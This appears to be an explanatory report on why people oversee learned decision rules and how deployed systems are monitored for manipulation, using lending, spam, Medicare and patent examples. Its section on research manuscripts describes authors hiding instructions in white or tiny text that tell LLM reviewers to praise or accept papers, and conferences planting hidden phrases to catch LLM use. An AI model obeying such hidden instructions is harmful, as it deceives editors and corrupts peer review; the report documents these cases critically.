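# Why people still oversee machine-learning decisions, and how deployed algorithms are monitored for manipulation

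## Learned decision rules and the people who watch them

A learned decision rule is a rule fitted to past data that turns facts about a case into a score or a decision. Banks use such rules to choose who gets a loan, insurers to choose which claims to pay, and social media companies to choose which posts stay up. Human oversight means that people can understand, check, correct or stop such an automated system. Monitoring means that people or software repeatedly measure the system in use to find out whether it still works as intended. Both matter more when someone, such as a loan applicant or a spammer, can gain by misleading the system. Manipulation means changing the system's inputs or training data to get a decision that the true facts would not justify.

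Finance has some of the better figures on how common these systems are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026), in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 57% of the financial firms in its survey used AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk, pilots included. Of the 196 UK firms that replied to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The UK figure covers much more than decision rules, because generative AI, which produces text or images, made up 56% of the systems these firms reported.

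### From past cases to a score

A hypothetical online lender, with figures invented for illustration, receives 100,000 applications for personal loans a month and uses software to score each one. Six reviewers check individual decisions. Each can read about 25 files a day, so the team can read 3,000 in a month of 20 working days. The other 97,000 applicants get a decision that no person has looked at.

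The lender builds its rule from old loans. For each loan it has the features, which are the facts on the application form (income, time at the current address, number of recent credit applications), and the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A fitting procedure then looks for the combination of features that best predicts the outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe many automated decision systems as solutions to prediction problems of this sort in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

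One of the simplest methods is logistic regression. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's features, and the b's are the weights that make the formula best fit the old loans. If the right-hand side is −2.2 for some applicant, the odds of default are about 1 to 9, and p is 10%. If one more recent credit application adds 0.4 to the sum, p rises to about 14%. The 0.4 came from the data and not from anyone at the lender, which is the main difference between this formula and a rule that a manager wrote down and can defend. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction for US banks. It uses "model" for methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates, and excludes simple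 arithmetic and fixed rule-based software with no such theory behind them.

The lender wants to know whether this person will be able and willing to pay over the next two years, which nobody can observe on the day of the application. It therefore uses time at the current address as a proxy, a measurable feature that tends to go with what the lender cares about. An applicant can often change a proxy without changing what it stands for. For example, leaving last month's move off the form makes the applicant's time at the current address look longer without making them a safer borrower.

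The recorded outcome may also be a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. "Missed three payments within a year" is easy to look up, but it covers both people who could never afford the loan and people who lost a job and later paid in full. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists this mismatch among the recurring flaws of such systems.

### Cut-offs and the two kinds of error

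To turn a score into a decision, the lender sets a cut-off and refuses everyone whose score is above it. The course text *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* mentions 0.5 as a common choice. That would be far too high for a lender, who would end up lending to people with nearly even odds of default.

A better cut-off follows from the cost of being wrong. A false positive is a case that the rule flags as bad when it is fine; here, a refused applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a bad case that the rule lets through; here, a loan that ends in default. (The same words apply when software looks for manipulation. An honest application that it flags is then the false positive.) Write c₊ for the cost of a false positive and c₋ for the cost of a false negative. Refusing an applicant with default probability p costs (1 − p) × c₊ on average, and lending costs p × c₋. Refusal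 is cheaper when

p > c₊ / (c₊ + c₋).

With equal costs this gives 0.5. Our lender forgoes $200 of profit when it turns away a good customer and loses $1,800 on a default, so its cut-off is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. A month might then look like this:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 67,000 | 3,000 | 70,000 |
| Refused | 25,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 92,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |

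The rule makes 28,000 errors, which cost $10.4 million. Approving everybody would cost $14.4 million, so the lender is right to use the rule. Moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the lender needs a better score to reduce both. Defaults among approved applicants show up after some months, but refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the lender can't identify the 25,000 false positives.

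Course notes from the University of Toronto cite a theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the rule with the lowest expected cost is always a single cut-off on the true probability. But lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University distinguish the true risk, which nobody knows, from the score, which may or may not be a good estimate of it. The 10% cut-off makes sense only if about one in ten applicants who score around 10% would default. Statisticians call a score with this property calibrated. A successful manipulation makes the score wrong for one applicant, so that someone with a real risk of 30% scores 6% and gets the loan.

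### Why a good test result can mislead

Before launch, the lender sets aside some of its old loans, fits the rule to the rest, and checks the rule's scores for the loans it set aside against what happened to them. The Federal Reserve lists this "out-of-sample" testing alongside "out-of-time" testing, in which the test cases come from a different period than the cases used for fitting. The out-of-time test is harder because conditions have had time to change. Both tests use past cases, so their results apply to next month's applicants only if those applicants resemble the old ones and the features still relate to default in the same way.

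Wang and colleagues say that training data rarely match the setting in which an organisation uses the rule. Such a mismatch can arise through drift, which is any change over time in a system's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. A recession causes drift, and so does an advertising campaign that brings in younger applicants. The system's own decisions can cause it too. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of courts that set higher bail for defendants who are predicted to reoffend, which can itself make them more likely to do so. A lender that charges risky customers more interest may likewise push some of them into default.

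Another cause is that people may adapt their answers to get the decision they want, which is hard to test for. If the old loans date from before the rule existed, their applicants had no reason to tailor their answers to it. Excellent test results on those loans can therefore provide very little evidence of how the rule will perform once applicants have worked out what it rewards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that an automated system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and notes that road markings may be missing, damaged or deliberately altered. The EDPS adds that a human driver can help in such cases, but only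 with enough time to react and controls that allow the driver to intervene.

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight is usually described as having a "human in the loop", but writers use the phrase for different things. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it combines three traditions. In aviation, a person must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a person must authorise the consequential act. In machine learning, people's responses become further training data. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a version with three roles that fits the lender well.

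| Role | What the person does | At the lender | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves each decision | Signs off every loan above $10,000 | Rubber-stamping when the volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches, and steps in on exceptions | Can stop a loan that software has flagged | Fading attention; too many alerts |
| Over the loop | Sets goals and reviews totals | Sets the 10% cut-off; reads monthly default rates | Late discovery of drift and of harm to individuals |

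An alert is a case or pattern that monitoring software flags for attention.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in" the loop from a person "on" the loop by their causal role. When a person is in the loop, no decision comes out without their contribution. When a person is on the loop, decisions come out by default, and the person can change or block them. The difference is easy to miss on paper. An older scale of automation has a level at which the computer acts if a human approves, and directly above it a level at which the computer acts unless a human vetoes in time. But when the lender's reviewers all go to lunch, no loans go out until they return if they are in the loop, whereas every loan goes out if they are on it.

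The terms for people over the loop are less settled. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a related idea from the EU's 2019 guidelines, the "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. Baum and Laux have no third category, and treat both periodic review and setting limits in advance as kinds of on the loop. They agree that this kind of work changes future decisions but not the current one. Their test is whether a person can act before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. If a lender holds the day's approvals overnight for a reviewer to read, it can still stop a bad loan, but once it has paid out, it can only adjust the rule for future loans.

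Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the roles according to the stakes, and the lender has little choice. A reviewer reads 500 files a month, so putting a person in the loop for every application would take 200 reviewers, and the lender has six. If 1,000 applications a month are for more than $10,000, signing those off takes a third of the team's time, and all other review has to fit within the remaining 2,000 files.

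We also can't tell from a role's name whether the person in it does any good. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that "human in the loop" is now used to suggest safety while hiding what people actually do. By Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine signing has become. But the EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, is only one of the things that can reduce the role to a formality. In Poland between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers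 discouraged or forbade overrides.

### One decision or the whole system

Cutting across the three roles is a difference in what people look at. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, in which somebody halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which somebody studies many outputs together and then retrains or redesigns the system. Their examples come from a hospital. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, and a designer who tracks drift across many cases is doing systemic oversight. (They add a compliance layer, for people who enforce regulations and contracts.)

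Reviewing individual files and monitoring totals each catch problems that the other misses. Suppose a reviewer at the lender opens a file with a stated income of $3,150 a month and a matching payslip, and finds nothing wrong. A simple count shows that 1,900 applicants stated an income between $3,100 and $3,200 this month, compared with 600 in a normal month. The increase might come from manipulation or from a large local employer raising wages, and somebody has to open files to find out. Conversely, the lender's totals can look steady while the software refuses one woman because it has confused her record with that of someone with the same name.

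Banks have long monitored models at the level of the whole system. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. This guidance replaced a 2011 document, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative AI and AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). The US standards agency NIST covers AI systems more broadly in its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and calls monitoring after deployment crucial because these systems' behavior varies and is hard to predict.

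Practice seems to lag behind policy. Of the 105 firms that completed the full UK survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. The firms were also cautious about handing over individual decisions. While 80% had deployed AI agents, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and just 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. The firms reported these figures themselves, and the regulators present them as evidence about the firms that took part, so I would not read the percentages as exact for the industry. The figures also don't show how many of the firms that monitor are looking for manipulation in particular.

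## What counts as manipulating a learned system

A firm can monitor for manipulation only if it can tell it apart from other reasons a score is wrong or has changed. Suppose an applicant's file at the online lender shows six years at the current address, but the applicant moved there six weeks ago. This is an ordinary error if a clerk mistyped the entry or the applicant misread the question. The file would look the same if the applicant had hidden the move to get a loan that the true facts would not justify, which is manipulation.

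People can also change the facts themselves. Someone who pays off a credit card before applying gets a better score and is a better risk, so the more favourable decision is justified. That is real improvement, even if the applicant did it only for the score.

Drift differs from the other categories because it can have any cause, including manipulation. A few hundred forged payslips would shift applicants' stated incomes, and the lender would see this as drift.

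Gaming is manipulation by the people being judged, who change their own features without changing what the features stand for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books do well. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues reserve "gaming" for tactics that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. In this report, the word also covers lies that people tell about themselves, since a made-up book count misleads the school in the same way.

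### Who acts and what they change

| Type | Who acts | What they change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed conduct | The person being judged | Their own features | Putting off a house move until the loan comes through |
| Fabricated evidence | The person being judged, or a helper | The record of those features | A forged payslip |
| Crafted inputs | Anyone who can submit an input | Details that sway the software but that people overlook | A banned image, altered so slightly that it looks the same, which a filter now lets through |
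| Corrupted training data or user reports | Anyone whose data or reports the system uses | What the system learns or counts | Many accounts reporting one person's posts |
| Hidden instructions | The writer of a text | What a language model reads | Invisible text in a document |
| Insider changes | Staff or contractors | The rule, its cut-off or its records | An employee marking a friend's income as verified |

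The types can overlap. If the lender later fits a new rule to loans that people obtained with forged payslips, the forgeries also corrupt its training data. The damage then extends beyond those loans, because the new rule makes errors on other applicants too. Unlike everyone else in the table, insiders may not need to fool the rule and may be able to edit the records that would expose them.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) explain in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* where the people being judged can manipulate such a system. The system depends on three links: a record stands in for a feature, the features predict an outcome, and the outcome stands in for what the decision maker wants to know. An applicant can break the first link by faking the record, or the second by changing their conduct. Applicants can't change the last link, because the lender chooses which outcome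 to predict. Cofone and Strandburg think changed conduct is the main threat, since organisations can check records with third parties and few people can hack a credit bureau. But a lender that accepts an applicant's address without checking it is still vulnerable to false records.

Cofone and Strandburg also discuss a tactic that the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky call obfuscation. A drug ring might send out many innocent travellers who fit the smuggler's profile to hide the few real smugglers among them. This doesn't change the smugglers' own scores, but it wears out the people who check the alerts. Cofone and Strandburg expect the tactic to be too expensive in most settings outside law enforcement.

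### When gaming does harm

People respond to rules all the time, and much of that is harmless or useful. Cofone and Strandburg propose that, whatever the person's motive, gaming is socially harmful only when it makes the proxy less informative about the decision maker's underlying goal. The decision maker then makes worse decisions or has to spend more on screening.

A borrower might repay a debt to raise a credit score. In a similar example from Cofone and Strandburg, someone learns that lenders reward punctual payment and low borrowing relative to salary, and changes their habits accordingly. This passes the test because the chance of repayment rises along with the score. If the borrower instead clears the debt with money from a brother who wants it back in two weeks, this fails the test because the score rises by just as much while the borrower owes as much as before.

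Preparing for a test can be real learning or manipulation. A student who practises algebra for an exam learns algebra, but one who memorises a trick for spotting wrong multiple-choice answers gets a higher mark without learning any. If coaching adds ten points to every student's score, a college that ranks students by score still picks the same people, but if only some students can afford coaching, the ranking becomes less informative. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) uses the SAT, an American college admission test, to motivate a model in which raising the same feature is harder for one group than for another.

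Suppose a patent office's software looks for earlier inventions with similar wording, and an applicant coins a new name for a familiar kind of hinge. The search finds nothing, and the office may grant a patent on something that already exists. This is harmful because finding few matches becomes weaker evidence that an invention is new. An applicant who coins a word because the invention really is new doesn't weaken that evidence.

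Mass reporting is the hardest of these cases. A platform counts user reports as a sign that a post breaks its rules, and 500 members of a group agree to report everything a rival writes. The reports now measure how well organised the group is, which fails the test. Some of the rival's posts may break the rules all the same, and then the platform reaches the right decision from a signal that has become worse. (By the definitions used here this is manipulation but not gaming, because the platform is judging the rival and not the group.)

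Cofone and Strandburg take the point further, in an argument they admit is more controversial. Suppose a parole board wants to hold only prisoners who are likely to be violent, but its software predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner with a drug addiction and no tendency to violence lies about the addiction, gets a lower score and is released. The lie fooled the software but led to the decision the board would have wanted. The lie is not manipulation as defined here, because the true facts justified the release. But the board still can't welcome such lies in general, because violent prisoners can tell them too.

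The test also gives an odd answer if we read it too literally, because what matters is whether decisions get worse. If every borrower started to pay on time, punctual payment would no longer distinguish one borrower from another, and the proxy would carry no information. Yet nobody would be worse off, because the lender could safely lend to all of them.

Cofone and Strandburg think that, in practice, gaming is harmful in only a narrow range of cases. The proxy has to be loosely tied to the goal, people have to be able to change it and gain enough to justify doing so, and they have to know roughly how the rule combines its features. If the rule uses hundreds of features, they may need to change many at once. Cofone and Strandburg therefore distrust organisations that cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues also distrust secrecy, because details leak and outsiders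 can often work out a rule from its decisions.

### The cost of raising the bar

The basic model of strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues set out, is a game with two moves. First the organisation publishes its rule. Then each person, knowing the rule, may change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). They do so when

gain from the better decision > c(x, x′),

and they choose the cheapest change that is enough. The organisation wants its decisions on the changed features to match the right decisions on the original ones.

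We can apply this model to the lender by converting its default probabilities into points, where more points mean a safer borrower and 60 points corresponds to the 10% cut-off. Approval is worth 40 to every applicant and each extra point costs 10, in a unit that covers money, time and risk. An applicant can therefore gain up to four points before the cost exceeds the benefit, and one who is exactly four points short breaks even. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, assume that this person makes the change, whereas Hardt and colleagues assume the person does not. The figures below use the first assumption.

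With the cut-off at 60, everyone whose true score is between 56 and 59 buys the missing points and gets a loan. The lender can respond by raising the cut-off to 64. An applicant with a true 59 would now need five points, which cost 50, and gives up. But an applicant with a true 60, who deserves the loan, has to buy four. If there are 1,000 applicants at each whole score from 56 to 63, the totals are:

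| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants approved | Spent by unqualified applicants | Spent by qualified applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 62 | 2,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

With the cutoff at 64, the lender is as accurate as it was before anyone gamed the score. Applicants spend the same total as they did under the old cutoff, but now the people spending it are those who should have had the loan anyway. Those with a true score of 60 spend 40 to get a loan worth 40 to them, so they end up no better off than if they had been refused.

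Milli and colleagues call the average cost to deserving people the social burden. If 70,000 applicants deserve a loan, the burden rises from zero to about 1.4 each. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any cut-off that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one also increases the burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which may lead to a compromise cut-off such as 62. They note that these costs occur in American lending, where even creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to improve their scores.

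Raising the cut-off works here because each point costs every applicant the same, and weaker applicants have to add more points than stronger ones. If the cost differs between applicants, a higher cut-off can shut out people who qualify. Suppose each point costs one group 20, perhaps because its members have less time or worse advice. They can afford only two points, so those with a true score of 60 or 61 can't reach 64, and the lender refuses them. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group grows as the institution becomes more accurate. The model also assumes that everyone who would gain from gaming does it, so an applicant with a true 61 who refuses on principle doesn't get the loan.

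In this model, an applicant can change the score but not the outcome it is meant to predict. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) contrasts it with a 2019 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which people can really improve. Allowing for real improvement can reverse the conclusion about social cost. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), a rule built on features that cause the outcome can leave people better off, whereas one that relies on correlations alone risks gaming. This gives the lender a reason to put more weight on existing debts, which affect a borrower's ability to pay, than on time at the current address. That weighting does not help with forged records of those debts.

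### Spam filters

Email spam is one of the longest-running cases. Since the early 2000s, filters have used messages that users marked as spam to learn which words and other features to look for. Spammers responded by misspelling telltale words, padding their messages with innocent text and putting the sales pitch into an image. Operators retrained the filters, and the spammers changed their messages again. Hardt and colleagues cite research going back to 2004 on learning against such opponents, with spam and network intrusion as the typical examples.

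In their model, some signs of spam last longer than others because changing or removing them takes away more of the message's value to the spammer. Misspelling a word reduces that value very little, but removing the link to malicious software destroys it, because the purpose of the message was to deliver the link. A filter that relies on the link is therefore harder to game than one that relies on vocabulary. Cofone and Strandburg recommend proxies that are closely tied to the goal for the same reason.

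Spammers can manipulate a filter through user feedback as well as through the text of their messages. Filters learn from people who click "not spam", so a spammer who controls many accounts can vouch for their own messages. Social platforms have a similar problem with votes. According to a 2014 paper quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, the discussion site Reddit published its code but kept secret the part that blurs vote counts, to stop automated accounts from exploiting it.

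Spam is simpler than credit in one respect, because a filter's designers need not care how much their defences burden the spammer. Hardt and colleagues point out that early work treated the contest as zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They say this fits poorly where both sides can gain, as when a good student gets into a good college. A lender wants most of its applicants to succeed, so it has to consider the burden it places on them.

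### Hidden text in research manuscripts

Journals and conferences ask researchers to judge whether a manuscript should be published. Some of these reviewers now give the manuscript to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a document and write an assessment of it. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to such models in their papers, in white or microscopic type. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. In ten, the instructions were to write a positive review; in three, to recommend acceptance; in two, to do both; and in three, to praise specific strengths and mention specific trivial weaknesses.

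Hidden instructions in a paper can influence an LLM's review because the model may not distinguish them from the text it should assess. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models are highly vulnerable and others much more resistant. Whether hidden instructions work therefore depends on which model the reviewer uses and what the reviewer asks it to do.

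Some people defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, and would not ask for praise. These instructions are also harmful by Cofone and Strandburg's test, because a favourable review that the author has dictated is no evidence that the research is good.

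The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar position that month. Its *Publication Ethics* classes a hidden prompt that seeks a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs. The organisers compare it to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take one. They had found a handful of accepted papers with such prompts but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away.

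Penalties have since become harsher. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, quotes an author who added a hidden prompt to a paper without consulting the co-authors. A major conference rejected the paper without review, although its rules did not explicitly ban hidden prompts. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids such prompts and allows the organisers to reject every submission by the same author, whether or not all the co-authors knew. ICML also announced that it would run detection software on submissions, and exempted prompts that only reveal whether a reviewer used an LLM.

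The organisers then used hidden text themselves, to catch reviewers who used LLMs. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any LLM to include both in its review. The chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was strong evidence that an LLM had been used. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs, and a person checked every one. If a flagged reviewer was serving in return for a submission of their own, the organisers rejected that submission. They rejected 497 papers this way because of how the reviewers had reviewed, not because the papers contained hidden prompts.

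Text that authors hide in their papers can therefore reach an LLM even where LLMs are banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a survey taken after the ICML reviews, in which 22.5% of the responding reviewers who worked under the ban reported using an LLM anyway. People who chose to answer may differ from the rest, but the trap probably caught only a small part of the use. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste the model's output straight into the form. By contrast, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has, since its 2026 conference, given every paper an AI-written review without a score, alongside the human ones.

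Traps of this kind can also get innocent authors into trouble. When NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid its own instructions in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer found them while reviewing a paper and at first rejected it because he thought its authors were cheating. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

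In July 2025 Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026 at least one such paper had appeared, in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, and the publisher had retracted it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The same article describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, who searches papers for signs of misconduct, found an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal version omits the instruction. Lin had warned that authors could remove the text before publication, so counts based on public papers are minimums. The technique has also spread beyond research. Techdirt's *prompt injection* stories include a plaintiff caught in 2026 hiding instructions to AI tools in court filings.

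Software can find hidden text by comparing what a file contains with what a person sees on the page, but some manipulation leaves no such difference. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording an abstract without changing the science raised one AI reviewer's ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 and another's by 0.88. The rewording took five minutes and cost about $1. This method breaks no rule against hidden prompts, but it fails Cofone and Strandburg's test because it raises the score without improving the research. It also weakens their argument that complexity protects learned systems, because it worked without any knowledge of the reviewing model. A conference can't simply ban it, because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

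## The argument that people must keep watching

In Gal's experiment, a reworded abstract got a better rating from an AI reviewer, and nothing in the text showed that anyone had tried to influence the result. Cases like this suggest that an organisation can't test a learned system once, release it and leave it to run. The argument for that view has six premises:

1. Learned decision rules rely on proxies.
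2. People with a stake in the decision can change some proxies for less than they gain by it.
3. Nobody can foresee all their methods when training the model, and they adapt after its release.
4. A successful manipulation gives the model the same inputs as a good case would, so the model's own confidence gives no warning.
5. Detecting manipulation therefore takes information from outside the model's inputs.
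6. People supply or interpret some of that information better than the available software does.

If all six are true, monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use, and it has to include people.

Only premise 6 gives people a part in the monitoring. If software could do that work equally well, the online lender would still have to monitor its rule, but it would not need its six reviewers. The need to keep monitoring comes mainly from premise 3, because a builder who could train a model against every method of manipulation before release would have little reason to look for it afterward. Premises 3 and 6 are empirical claims that only experiments and experience with real systems can settle. Reasoning and examples can do more to settle the other four.

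The argument also takes for granted that manipulation does enough damage to be worth finding. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), an economic analysis of automated decisions, gives a condition for this. In simplified form, checking a decision pays when

(1 − a) × (r + p) > cost of the check,

where a is the chance that the algorithm is right, r is the reward for a right decision and p is the penalty for a wrong one. Correcting a silly recommendation on a TV website gains the owner almost nothing, so nobody would pay a person to do it. A mistake in a nuclear power station is another matter.

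### Earlier versions

The closest published version of this argument is in Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal's study of patent examination, *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020). Patent applicants can defeat a software search by renaming a familiar part, like the hinge in the earlier example. The law lets them coin hyphenated words and give existing words new meanings. Maryland Smith Research's *Machine Learning Has a Flaw. It's Gullible* (2020), a summary from the university where Starr and Agarwal worked, reports that the researchers accept an algorithm could in theory keep learning to correct for such tactics. But because applicants can keep changing how they write, the researchers consider it "practically impossible" to train the algorithm against this behaviour.

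Choudhury and colleagues describe the software's inputs as incomplete, because the text leaves out something the search needs. An examiner who knows the field can supply the missing information by recognising the hinge under its new name. This example covers premises 5 and 6 as well as premise 3.

Their claim about training is stronger than the argument needs, since premise 3 is true if even a few harmful methods get past the training. The claim is also most plausible for free text, which people can rephrase without limit, and less plausible for something like a loan form with six boxes, where an applicant has far fewer ways to change the input.

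In August 2026 the United Nations University published a more recent version of this argument, Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*. Marwala warns that a system can pass every test and still have weaknesses its creators never anticipated, and he calls for continuous auditing, real-time monitoring and independent oversight. He also points out that market participants may now be AI agents, which work nonstop and can explore every incentive in a system. That strengthens the case for continued monitoring, but it doesn't show that people should do it. Several of the measures he recommends, such as cryptographic verification, are jobs for software.

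### Proxies and the cost of faking them

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, shows how proxies work when a lot of money depends on them. More than half of those eligible get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, and pays more for sicker members. Nobody can observe in advance how much care a member will need, so a public model calculates a risk score from the diagnoses the insurer submits. An extra diagnosis can therefore raise the payment whether or not the member has the condition. Reporting unsupported diagnoses is called upcoding.

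Premise 1 can hold even when software seems to judge exactly what the decision depends on. A toll-road camera reads the number plate, but the toll company wants to know who owes the money. The plate is only a stand-in for that, and a driver can turn a 3 into an 8 with black tape. For predictions, the premise is nearly true by definition, because a lender that could observe whether someone will repay would not need a model.

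Premise 2 has more evidence behind it. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that federal audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. UnitedHealth, however, says an external review found that medical records supported almost 97% of diagnoses from its home visits (Parduhn, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*, 2026). That review covered only home-visit diagnoses, so both results can be right.

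Individuals respond to such incentives too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to look poorer. It also cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who could get benefits. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

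However, some features are too hard to be worth faking, and the argument doesn't apply to a rule that uses only those. Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is to change different phone habits in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that imitated the ones digital lenders use to score borrowers by their phone habits, and offered people money to change particular habits, such as how many calls they made in a week. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. People also found it harder to change how much their talk time varied than to change its average.

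A lender could use these results to choose features that are harder to fake, but applicants can still change most behaviour with enough money or effort. Discarding every feature that is easy to fake would also lose information about honest applicants. And features can become easier to fake over time. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, argue that the cost of manipulation depends on an algorithm's past decisions. If lenders start to reward incoming calls, for example, somebody may start a business that calls people for a small fee. A lender that relies on features being hard to fake therefore has to keep checking that they still are.

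### Why the model's confidence gives no warning

Suppose two people apply to the lender with the same stated income, address history and number of recent credit applications. One has told the truth and the other has forged a payslip. The lender's formula calculates the probability of default from only those features, so both applicants get the same score, say 6%, although the forger's true risk is 30%. Any measure of confidence calculated from the same features will also be the same for both.

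This holds exactly only when the forgery is perfect, and real forgeries often aren't. An anomaly detector, software that flags unusual inputs, can catch a payslip from a company that doesn't exist. The scores can also show a suspicious pattern even when no single file is suspicious. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 60 points, applicants with true scores from 56 to 59 gained just enough points to pass, so the lender would see 5,000 applicants at exactly 60 and only 1,000 at 61.

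Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's Gaming the System?* that anomaly detectors still miss a good deal because they assume manipulated inputs are unusual. That assumption may be wrong if many people manipulate their inputs, since manipulated files are then part of the norm, or if each person makes only a small change.

Detectors also have trouble with crafted inputs, such as a banned image altered too slightly for people to notice. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that reliably catches changes up to a certain size could build a classifier that labels images correctly despite changes up to half that size. Given an altered image, the classifier searches all the images that differ from it by up to half the detector's limit, finds one that the detector accepts, and copies its label.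 The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is among those images. The copied label is correct because every image searched is within the detector's full limit of the original, and in that range the detector rejects any image that would be wrongly labelled.

The search takes far too much computing to be useful, but the proof can be used to check other people's claims. Tramèr looked at 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time, which is a reason to doubt those results. Detectors can still catch careless forgeries, so premise 4 is best read as a matter of degree. The better the manipulation, the less warning the model or a detector gives.

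### What outside information can reveal

If an honest file and a forged file contain the same facts, no calculation on those facts can tell them apart, but a phone call to the employer can. In such cases, premise 5 follows directly from premise 4, with the same exception for clumsy manipulation.

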